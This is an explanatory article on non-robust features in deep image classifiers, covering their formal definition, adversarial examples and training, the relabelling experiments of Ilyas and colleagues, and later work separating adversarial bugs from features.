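# Non-robust features in deep networks: how they are classified and how their internal functions are studied

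## What is a non-robust feature?

In machine learning, a non-robust feature is a pattern in data that helps a program predict the right answer, but that a very slight change to the data can reverse. The term comes from research on image recognition. Besides ears and a tail, a photograph of a dog may contain faint regularities in its pixel values that are more common in photographs of dogs than of cats. A program can use those regularities to recognise dogs. Someone can then fool the program into labelling the dog a cat by shifting each pixel by an amount too small to see.

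### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, one label from a fixed list. Most modern image classifiers are deep neural networks, which process the image in a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer consists of many units, and each unit computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. The last layer computes a score for each label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score.

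Training adjusts a network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, over many passes through a set of labelled images. The aim is to lower the loss, which is high when the scores favour wrong labels. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on images not used in training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best test accuracy of 99.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

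A network with high test accuracy can still fail badly when someone tampers with its input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made barely visible changes to photographs that a network had classified correctly, and the network then labeled them "ostrich". They called such inputs adversarial examples. The changes must be deliberate. In their tests on handwritten digits, the network still correctly classified about half of the digits when random noise made them hardly readable, but it misclassified all of them after tailored changes roughly a sixteenth as large.

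Attackers find these changes using gradients, which are also used to train networks. In training, the gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. An attacker instead computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, then moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, shifting every pixel up or down by the same small amount. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

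The attacker works within a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the test allows. Images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write budgets as fractions of 255. Under a budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every value in the image by up to 8. The usual budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Other rules cap the total change across the image or allow small rotations. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that which rule is right depends on the subject matter.

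Goodfellow and colleagues also explained how such small changes can have such large effects. Take a unit that simply adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, always in the harmful direction, moves the sum by ε × m × n. The budget per pixel stays the same as images get bigger, while the effect grows with the number of pixels. Even a very simple classifier, which told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors, got 99% wrong under this attack. (The budget there was a quarter of the full brightness range. Digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them after a change of that size.)

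The main defence is adversarial training. Engineers alter images to fool the current network, train it on those images with their correct labels, and repeat this throughout training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) framed this as two nested searches. The inner search looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer search looks for the weights that minimise this worst-case loss. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly, and 45.8% under their 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel compared at that budget classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, and 75.28% under attack.

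### The definition

The standard definition comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a task with two classes, where the correct label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that takes an input x and returns a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. They shift and scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data, which makes features measured in different units comparable.

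A feature is useful if, for some ρ (rho) greater than zero,

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over the data. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the sign of the feature matches the label, so the condition requires that the feature correlates with the correct answer. A feature that reliably points the wrong way is just as good, because its negative, −f, is then useful.

A useful feature is robustly useful if, for some γ (gamma) greater than zero,

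E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here δ (delta) is a change to the input, and Δ(x) is the set of changes the budget permits. "Inf", short for infimum, means the lowest value that any permitted change can produce. It is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate change for each image, knowing both the image and its label.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Strictly, Ilyas and colleagues require that it fail to be robustly useful even for γ = 0, which means its worst-case average is negative. An attacker can then make the feature point, on average, to the wrong class.

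Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, restate the definition for many classes. The feature returns one number per class, and both conditions apply to the number for the correct class. They also stress that non-robust features belong to the data, and that some adversarial examples exploit a fault of one particular network rather than any non-robust feature.

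Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted sum of features, and the sign of the sum is its prediction. Ordinary training gives weight to any feature that correlates with the label, however fragile the correlation is, because doing so lowers the loss. Adversarial training computes the loss under the worst allowed change to the input, so weight on a non-robust feature raises the loss. Ilyas and colleagues then tested experimentally whether real networks fit this model.

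### A worked example

Tsipras and colleagues described a simple setting in which the most accurate feature is non-robust. It is easiest to follow with numbers that suit a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each).

Suppose we scale brightness from 0 to 1 and measure each value as a difference from its usual level. On average, every value is 0.01 higher in one class and 0.01 lower in the other, but each also carries independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the signal. A classifier that guessed the class from the sign of one value would be right about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

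Averaging all 3,072 values leaves the signal at 0.01, because it has the same sign in every value. The noise mostly cancels, so its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of about 55 (the square root of 3,072), to 0.0018. The signal is therefore about 5.5 standard deviations from zero, the decision boundary between the classes. A classifier that used this average would misclassify fewer than one in fifty million images.

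The attacker needs only to move every value by 0.02 towards the other class. That is about 5/255, well inside the usual budget, and a fifth of the noise already in each value. The typical value in the first class goes from +0.01 to −0.01, which puts the average 5.5 standard deviations on the wrong side, so the classifier now gets these inputs wrong as reliably as it got them right before. Averaging gives no protection because the 3,072 small changes all point the same way and do not cancel.

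Tsipras and colleagues pair these weak signals with a different kind of feature, one extra input that is always +1 or −1 and matches the label, say, 95% of the time. The table gives the average of y · f(x) for each feature after the worst change each budget permits.

| Feature | No change | 1/255 | 4/255 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel value | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Average of all 3,072 values | 0.98 | 0.60 | −0.56 | −0.98 |
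| Extra input, right 95% of the time | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

On unmodified images, the pixel average predicts the label better than the extra input does, and training for accuracy alone will favour it. A change of 0.02 reverses the average's correlation with the label but hardly affects the extra input. In the 1/255 column, the average still correlates with the label, so at that budget it is a robust feature by the definition. It becomes non-robust once the budget passes 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Strictly, then, a claim that a feature is non-robust is incomplete without a specified budget.

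In real photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, so averaging them cancels much less noise than it would if they varied independently. Still, networks may plausibly work by pooling many weak signals into one strong one, which researchers call an ensemble feature.

### Two senses of "feature"

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is a function of the input, such as the average pixel value, and it exists whether or not any network computes it. In interpretability research, which studies how trained networks work internally, "feature" usually means a component of the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the candidates: a single unit, a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted combination of units), an entry in a dictionary of directions that a second network learns, or a node in a circuit (a small subnetwork that produces some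 behaviour).

Whether to treat single units or directions as features is an old question. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activated a given unit had something recognisable in common. The images that most strongly activated a random direction, meaning a random combination of units, had just as much in common. This suggests that single units are no more natural as features than directions are.

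Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers also use "feature" for what a component detects, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. They recommend borrowing a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a vehicle, the internal state that carries information, and its content, what that information is about. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, avoid this ambiguity by using "feature" for a unit in the network's second-to-last layer and "pattern" for what the unit responds to in the image.

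A unit's activation is a number that depends on the input, so every unit computes a feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and researchers can test it for usefulness and robustness like any other function. But a feature in that sense need not correspond to a single unit. A network might use something like the pixel average through the joint effect of hundreds of units, none of which computes the average alone. Proof that a dataset contains a useful non-robust feature therefore does not show whether any component of a network corresponds to it, or where that component would be. The term "internal feature" refers to a unit or a direction, to distinguish the component from the function.

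### Human understanding and visible shortcuts

The two inequalities compare a feature before and after a small change, and the result doesn't depend on whether anybody can understand the feature. Yet people often use "non-robust" to mean "inscrutable". Some of the confusion goes back to Ilyas and colleagues, whose abstract calls these features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), a philosophical paper, uses the term to mean features that people cannot recognise. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) first describes the features as both brittle and uninterpretable, but later calls the lack of interpretability a side-effect of brittleness.

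Non-robust features can be understandable to people. The pixel average in the worked example is overall brightness, which is easy to understand, but the difference between the classes is too faint to notice. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that recognisable shapes, including a frog, emerge when researchers average the perturbations computed on several networks. Springer and colleagues argue that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of meaningful things, such as a cat's whiskers, that mean little when seen in isolation. Conversely, a robust feature can be meaningless to people. Almost no shopper can read a printed barcode, yet a change of 8/255 cannot turn its black bars white.

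Human perception does play a role earlier, when researchers choose the budget. Mądry and colleagues chose their set of permitted changes to capture which images look alike to a person. A different budget would change how the same features are classified, as the 1/255 column of the table showed.

Non-robust features also differ from the visible shortcuts often found in trained networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test images resembling the training images but fails on images from a different setting. In one of its examples, a network recognised cows by the grass behind them and failed on a cow at the beach. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's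 pneumonia rate to make its predictions. A photographer's watermark that appears on most pictures of one class would also be a shortcut.

Shortcuts such as grass or a metal token can be robust features by the definition, because they are plainly visible and shifting each pixel by 8/255 doesn't remove them. They are still bad features to rely on, because they can stop predicting the label when the setting changes. A non-robust feature is one that fails under a small, adversarial change to a single image. A feature can fail in both ways, and Geirhos and colleagues count some nearly invisible high-frequency patterns among shortcuts. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes a prevailing view that non-robust features in general are "spurious shortcuts", but the definition doesn't imply this. If the brightness difference in the worked example held in every setting, the pixel average would be non-robust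 without being spurious.

Adversarial training at 8/255 makes a network rely less on the pixel average, but does not by itself stop the network from using the metal token.

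## How do we know that networks rely on them?

The definition of a non-robust feature does not guarantee that real photographs contain any, or that networks use them. Adversarial examples might instead arise because a network, through some accident of training, reacts strongly to a pattern that has nothing to do with the classes. An attacker could exploit that reaction, and better training might remove it without reducing accuracy.

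*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. Researchers train a new network only on adversarial examples, each labelled with the wrong class that the first network assigned to it, then test the new network on ordinary photographs. If the attack only triggered a meaningless reaction, the new network will learn something meaningless and fail the test. If the attack added patterns that also appear in real images of the wrong class, the new network should do well.

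Ilyas and colleagues built two training sets of this kind from CIFAR-10, and two others by generating new images that reproduced a network's activations. They trained a fresh network on each set in the ordinary way and tested it on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so guessing scores about 10%.

### Copying a network's features into new images

The robust dataset starts from an adversarially trained network. Suppose the next training image is a frog. Ilyas and colleagues fed it to the network and recorded the activations in the second-to-last layer, which are all that the last layer uses to score the labels. They then took another training image at random, perhaps a truck, and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as the frog. In symbols, they looked for the image x′ that minimises

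‖ g(x′) − g(x) ‖

where x is the frog, g gives the second-to-last layer's activations, and the bars stand for the distance between the two lists of numbers. After 1,000 steps they labelled the result "frog" and moved on to the next image.

The search starts from an image chosen without regard to the label, in this case a truck, so any patterns it leaves unchanged cannot help predict the label "frog". Only the features that the adversarially trained network uses should connect the finished image to that label. A new network trained on such images should therefore be more robust, even without adversarial training of its own.

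The new network resisted attacks up to a point. The attacks could change each image by at most 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2.3/255 per value. At half this limit, the new network classified 48.2% of test images correctly, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original photographs and 82.5% for an adversarially trained one. At the full limit, the scores were 21.9%, 0% and 70.9%. The new network scored 85.4% on unmodified images. Since the same ordinary training produced a fragile network from the original photographs and a fairly robust one from another set of images, the fragility must depend partly on the training images.

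The non-robust dataset uses the same recipe, with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. The search can now use fragile features, and the finished image still looks much like the truck it started from, although its label is "frog". A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures scored 87.7% on ordinary photographs, but less than 1% under attack at half the budget. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar pattern when the new network had a different architecture (layout of layers) from the one used to build the images, so the images did not merely encode the first network's weights.

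Nothing limits how much the pixels can change in either set. The only evidence that no robust features of the frog got into the non-robust set is that its images look mislabelled. The robust set can also contain non-robust features, as Crawford and colleagues found when they repeated the experiment in 2026. A network trained on their robust set was 42.2% accurate against changes of up to 3/255 per value, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

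To find out why, Crawford and colleagues used the network trained on the robust set to build another set by the same method. The new images looked like their random starting images, just as they do when the method starts from an ordinary network. The researchers concluded that the network had gone back to using non-robust features. Their explanation is that robust features may be made up of many non-robust ones, so copying robust features into an image also copies non-robust ones. The robust dataset is therefore good evidence that the training images affect robustness, but it does not cleanly separate the two kinds of feature.

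### Adversarial examples with new labels

The other two sets do limit the change. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target class, altered the image within the 0.5 budget until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it with the target. A person sees, for example, an ordinary photograph of a cat labelled "deer".

In the random-target set, each image's target was drawn at random from all ten classes. Because about a tenth of the images keep their true label by chance, the visible content gives no information about the label. Cats, trucks and real deer are equally common among the images labelled "deer". The small change made to each image does correlate with its label. A new network trained on this set scored 63.3% on ordinary test photographs.

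In the shifted-target set, the target is always the next class on the CIFAR-10 list, so every cat is labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". The visible content predicts these labels perfectly, but a network that learned to call anything cat-shaped a deer would do very well on the training set and then mislabel real cats. To classify ordinary photographs correctly, a network has to learn from the small changes, even though the visible content predicts the training labels equally well. The new network scored 43.7% on ordinary photographs.

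The two-class example from the previous section shows how this works. In that example, the average of 3,072 pixel values was slightly higher in the first class, and an extra input of +1 or −1 matched the class 95% of the time. Suppose we lower every value in each image from the first class by 0.02 and label the image as the second class. Its average is now typical of the second class, but its extra input has barely changed and is usually still close to +1, which is typical of the first. We then do the reverse for images from the second class. A classifier trained on these modified images will correctly classify nearly all unmodified images if it learns from the average, but only 5% of them if it learns from the extra input.

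For the shifted set, 10% is the wrong baseline because a network that relied only on robust features would score lower than one that guessed. Ilyas and colleagues confirmed this with a control. They built a second shifted set by attacking an adversarially trained network, which mostly keeps its answer under such small changes, so a new network could learn little from the changes. A new network trained on that set scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted labels, which count "deer" as the right answer for a cat. The network trained on the original shifted set instead scored 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones.

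The table compares the original CIFAR-10 results with the replication by Crawford and colleagues. All figures are accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs.

| Training set | What connects image to label | Original, 2019 | Replication, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | Everything in the image | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Robust dataset | Features of an adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 84.5% |
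| Non-robust dataset | Features of an ordinary network | 87.7% | 81.5% |
| Random targets | The small change | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Shifted targets | The small change, with visible content pointing to the wrong class | 43.7% | 33.4% |

The shifted set shows the largest drop, and the type of attack may explain some of it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, also rebuilt that set. He got 33.2% accuracy when he capped the total change at 2.5, five times the original limit, and 23.7% when he capped the change to each value at 8/255, the kind of cap Crawford and colleagues use. In the second case, the new network's predictions matched the shifted labels 40.4% of the time, so networks do not always rely more on fragile features when these conflict with robust ones. Still, 23.7% is far more than a network would get from the visible content alone.

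Other checks support the basic result. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh were sceptical of the result until they reproduced it, and that no commentator's attempt to replicate it had failed. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of photographs, to check that their methods were not tuned to the usual test images. The random-target network scored 55% and the shifted-target network 44%. On a reduced version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, they scored 87.9% and 64.4%. These scores are harder to interpret because more than half of the ImageNet classes in that collection are dog breeds, so a network could do well by favouring dogs.

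### Is one network just copying another?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that this effect does not require the small changes. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with their wrong labels. He left the images unaltered. A new network trained only on these errors scored 49.7% on the test set.

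In a second experiment, Wallace trained a network to read handwritten digits, ran it on pictures of clothing, and recorded the digit it predicted for each picture. A dress might be labeled "8", for example. A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels correctly classified 91% of real handwritten digits.

Wallace interprets Ilyas and colleagues' result as a form of distillation, in which one network learns what another knows by training on its outputs. Even wrong answers pass on some of what the first network has learned. If a half-trained network labels a horse as a frog, the reason may be that the horse is standing on grass and frogs often appear against green. A new network trained on many such errors will learn to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs.

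Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the original team, accepted most of this but denied that it hurt their case. The second network need not have the first one's architecture, so it cannot be copying weights. It can learn the features the first network responds to, but these help on new photographs only if they are useful for telling the true classes apart. They also pointed out that labels matching the first network's answers are not enough to teach a new network the true classes. Nakkiran had built mislabelled adversarial examples whose labels matched those answers just as well, and a new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from them.

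The reply seems right to me about usefulness, but Wallace's experiments show that a network's ability to learn from wrong labels is weak evidence that the features it learned are fragile. The green background in the frog example is a robust feature, and his unaltered images contained many others. In the shifted set, unlike in his, the visible content leads to the wrong answer, so whatever produced the 43.7% accuracy must have been introduced by the small change to the images.

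### Can robust features leak into the small changes?

A small change could also shift a robust feature slightly toward the target label. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and is robust because an attacker can move it by at most 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, since half of the images labelled "cat" now show dogs. But the attack raises the feature by 0.1 in every image with the target "cat" and lowers it by the same amount in those with the target "dog". This creates a weak correlation in the right direction, which a new network could learn from.

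Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect of this leakage. He took ten simple features, each a weighted sum of pixel values, that he could prove were robust, and trained a classifier on the random-target set using only those. It scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Training with all the features gives 63.3%, so leakage accounts for at least a quarter of the gain over guessing. (Goh compares his result with 88%, which is the figure for ImageNet photographs.) The share could be higher, because more complex robust features might leak as well.

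On the shifted set, the same ten features scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. This is because, in the cat and dog example, the feature starts at −1 for a dog labelled "cat", and the attack can raise it only to −0.9, so it still indicates "dog". Leakage can slightly weaken the misleading association between feature and label, but cannot reverse it. The shifted set is therefore the better evidence, although its score is lower.

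The shifted set also addresses a loophole in the definition. A feature can count as useful and non-robust merely because it mixes a robust signal with a fragile, uninformative one. An attack on such a feature would flip only the uninformative part. The robust part would stay the same and be paired with the wrong label, so the new network would fail on ordinary photographs.

Another way to rule out help from the underlying photograph is to do without one. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with a single hidden layer and two classes, and worked out what the small change consists of. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the training images, with labels y₁, y₂ and so on equal to +1 or −1, then the change that pushes an image towards the target label t is

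η = ε · t · S / ‖S‖, where S = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + …

and the λ's are positive weights. The sum S adds up the images of one class and subtracts those of the other. A change that looks like noise is therefore a faint composite of the whole training set, and it points from one class to the other.

Both the mislabelled photographs and the changes made to them influence a new network trained on relabelled images. When the labels are random, the influence of the photographs largely cancels out. For a typical test image, it shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of training images N grows, while the influence of the changes shrinks only as 1/√N, so with enough images the changes have more influence. Kumano and colleagues also showed that a network can learn to classify natural images when trained only on random noise with such changes added.

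Their proof requires training images that are almost uncorrelated. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, removed that requirement for networks with a very wide hidden layer, and gave conditions under which the new network makes the same predictions as one trained on correctly labelled data. Both proofs concern networks much simpler than a ResNet-50. They explain why the relabelling experiments work, but neither shows whether the class information in the changes is robust or fragile, so the shifted set is still needed as evidence of fragility.

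### Why adversarial examples transfer

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, even networks with a different architecture or different training images. This effect, called transfer, would be hard to explain if each network had its own accidental weaknesses. When Nakkiran attacked one CIFAR-10 network with standard methods, a newly trained network gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer for 52.1% of the images under the 8/255 cap, and for 82.5% under his cap on the total change.

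If networks rely on non-robust features, we would expect adversarial examples to transfer between them. The features are in the data, so networks trained on similar photographs will tend to learn the same ones. When an attacker reverses one of these features in an image, the change affects every network that uses that feature.

Ilyas and colleagues predicted from this that some architectures would be better than others at learning the features a ResNet-50 uses, and that those architectures would also be easier to fool with adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50. They trained five architectures on the shifted set, which they had built with a ResNet-50, and measured accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also trained the same five architectures on the original photographs and attacked them with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The architectures that were more accurate after training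 on the shifted set were fooled more often.

The sample is only five architectures, and some may simply learn better from any data. But general ability would not explain why the better learners are easier to fool. The result also addresses a limitation of the relabelling experiments, where unusual training data made the new networks rely on fragile features. The networks in the transfer test had trained on normal photographs, with every robust feature available, and changes to the fragile features still changed their predictions.

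### What the accuracies leave open

Together these results show that ordinary photographs contain predictive information that networks use and people do not. Mouton and colleagues report the same for biomedical images. The scores do not measure how much a normal network depends on this information. The 43.7% score measures what a network can learn from small changes when the visible content misleads it, and a network trained on correct labels does not face that conflict. The original team also did not mean that every adversarial example works this way. Engstrom and colleagues state that some may exploit faults in a particular network.

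The experiments also never identify a feature. A trained network's gradients determined which pixels to change at each step, and the only test of the result was whether another network could learn from it. If training on altered cat images labelled "deer" helps a network recognise real deer, something in the altered pixels must be typical of deer. But the accuracy would be the same whether that was a single pattern or thousands of weak ones.

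## Which adversarial examples exploit faults of one network?

The relabelling experiments show that some adversarial examples contain patterns typical of the wrong class. Others may be adversarial bugs, which exploit a fault of one trained network and have no predictive pattern behind them. Nakkiran showed in 2019 that an attacker can produce them on purpose, and Crawford and colleagues later tried to measure how often ordinary attacks produce them by accident.

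### Examples that fool only one network

An ordinary attack tends to pick up real patterns along the way. Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a dog "plane". Photographs of planes usually contain blue sky, so the gradient will probably make the dog picture slightly bluer. Nakkiran wanted to keep that part out of the change. He trained the network he meant to attack, f, and ten more networks with the same architecture, f₁ to f₁₀, each from different random starting weights. He then altered each image, within the usual budget, to minimise

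L(f, x, target label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

where L(f, x, label) is the loss of network f on image x for the given label. The first term pushes f towards "plane", and the second keeps the other ten networks at "dog". Making the picture bluer helps with the first term but hurts the second, because the other networks also associate blue with planes. The search therefore favours changes that affect f alone.

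Under the 8/255 budget, these examples fooled f 98.6% of the time. A newly trained network outside the original ten gave the attacker's target label for only 0.8% of them, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. Nakkiran also used them to build a dataset with shifted labels, in which cats are labelled "deer" and each other class is similarly relabelled. A network trained on it scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones. It had learned to call cats deer from the visible content, and had apparently learned nothing useful from the small changes.

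Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern to exploit. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a classifier that adds up the pixels withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. He argues that the network's output has to change steeply over tiny distances to fit a white image labelled "black" that is surrounded by white images labelled "white". When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

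Nakkiran also used this to argue that the standard definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. For any robust feature, there is another function that agrees with it on every real image but changes sharply on slightly altered ones. The definition counts that function as a useful non-robust feature, so every dataset has non-robust features. This objection to the definition seems correct. The output of a network with a bug is also such a function, so distinguishing bugs from features requires a test beyond the definition.

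The original team replied that fixing the bugs would still leave the adversarial examples that come from features. They also noted that Nakkiran's dataset supported their account of transfer, since training on its non-transferring examples did not produce a network that generalized.

### Scoring a single example

Crawford and colleagues used this link between transfer and learning to score individual adversarial examples. For each network under attack, they trained four more with the same architecture and procedure but different random starting weights. They averaged the four outputs to get one list of label probabilities per image, f̃(x). An attack that altered a pattern in the data should also affect the four networks and change f̃, while an attack that used a fault of the first network should leave f̃ about the same.

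They measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two lists of probabilities. It is zero when the lists are identical and largest when they have no label in common. Confident networks produce larger distances in general, so the raw number needs a yardstick. The score is

JS_Δ = JS( f̃(x_src), f̃(x_adv) ) / ρ

where x_src is the original image, x_adv is the altered one, and ρ is the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved. If a real cat and a real deer are typically 0.8 apart, and the altered cat is 0.04 from the original, the score is 0.05. A score near 1 means the four networks see as big a difference as between a real cat and a real deer. A score near 0 suggests a bug.

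The method assumes that networks trained from different starting weights learn much the same features. Crawford and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such networks reach similar decision boundaries, especially convolutional networks such as the ResNets used here. The team also ran two checks.

The first check repeated Nakkiran's experiment, training new networks on relabelled training sets built from adversarial examples designed not to transfer. On ordinary photographs, the new networks scored 11.3% when trained with random targets and 7.8% with shifted targets, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples. Guessing would score 10%.

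The second check used random flips, crops, small rotations and slight colour changes. Engineers apply such alterations, called augmentations, to training images so that a network learns to ignore them. A pattern that the network learned from augmented data should therefore survive them. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255 and then augmented them. Ordinary ones kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Of those designed not to transfer, 3.9% kept it and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

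Both checks compare ordinary attacks with attacks built to avoid transfer, the two extremes of the scale. They show that scores at each extreme mean roughly what they should, but not where to draw a line between them. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous spectrum, and warn that the score may fail for architectures or datasets where training runs differ a lot in performance.

### How the mix changes with the budget

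The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 adversarial examples from a 100-step attack that scored below 0.05. The figures in brackets are the network's accuracy under that attack. The second and third rows are explained below.

| Network | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.4% (66.5%) | 32.3% (3.7%) | 10.4% (0.7%) | 0.1% (0.7%) |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 9.2% (79.1%) | 8.0% (7.5%) | 1.8% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.6%) |
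| Ordinary training on the robust dataset | – | 27.8% (42.2%) | 22.6% (9.3%) | 6.4% (2.0%) |
| Adversarial training | – | – | 29.8% (78.8%) | 26.1% (61.6%) |

For the ordinary network, about half of the successful examples look like bugs at the smallest budget, and almost none do at the usual budget. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need smaller changes than features, and that gradient attacks tend to exploit features once the budget is large enough. A smaller network trained on photographs of house numbers showed a similar decline, from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.6% at 8/255.

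Although the share of low-scoring examples falls between 1/255 and 3/255, their number rises from very roughly 14% of all test images to 29%, because attacks succeed far more often at 3/255. The bugs are still present at 8/255. Every change permitted at 1/255 is also permitted at 8/255, and Nakkiran found non-transferring examples for nearly every image he tried at the larger budget. A standard attack rarely produces them there because it continues after it has fooled the network, and the extra steps add patterns that other networks respond to as well. The 0.1% therefore describes the output of a standard attack and is not a good measure of how many bugs the network has.

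Adversarial training seems to protect against both kinds of adversarial example. At a budget of 5/255, low-scoring examples make up roughly 3% of all test images for the adversarially trained network and 10% for the ordinary one. Attacks on the adversarially trained network start to rely almost entirely on features only at a much larger budget, about 32/255.

### Sharp minima

Crawford and colleagues then nudged individual adversarial examples in random directions and plotted how the loss for the attacker's label changed. The loss changed about as gradually around a high-scoring example as it does around an ordinary photograph. Around a bug, it was low only in a narrow region, so almost any nudge raised it. This fits the augmentation result, although the plots show only selected examples.

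If bugs sit in sharp pits, a training method that discourages sharpness might remove them. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is one. Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change v to the weights themselves:

minimise over w the average of max over ‖v‖ < r of L(w + v, x, y)

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) resembles adversarial training, but it applies the worst-case change to the weights instead of the image. Other researchers had noticed that networks trained with SAM resist small attacks without losing accuracy on ordinary images, and had suggested that SAM makes networks learn more robust features.

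The table supports a different explanation, that SAM removed many of the bugs but left the non-robust features as fragile as before. At 1/255, SAM cut the share of low-scoring examples from 51.4% to 9.2% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. By 5/255 the gain in accuracy was gone. To test the features directly, Crawford and colleagues ran an attack that took its gradients only from the four other networks, so that it could not target faults of the network under test, and measured the smallest change that still fooled that network. This change averaged 0.013 per value (about 3.3/255) for both ordinary training and SAM, and 0.051 (13/255) for the adversarially trained network.

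This is good evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct, because the treatment affects only one of them. It also supports the original team's reply to Nakkiran. Removing every bug would still leave a network that fails at the usual perturbation budget.

### Useful to whom?

Three years earlier, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, had challenged the other half of the picture. They accepted that non-robust features help a network trained on labelled images, but argued that a truly useful feature should also help networks trained in other ways. They compared four:

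- supervised learning, which is ordinary training with labels;
- contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image;
- masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches;
- diffusion, which trains it to remove added noise.

The last three don't use labels. To test them, Li and colleagues trained each network on a robust or a non-robust dataset, built much as Ilyas and colleagues had built theirs. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its activations. A feature's relative usefulness is the resulting accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method reaches with the original photographs. Its cross-paradigm usefulness is the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, cross-paradigm usefulness was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

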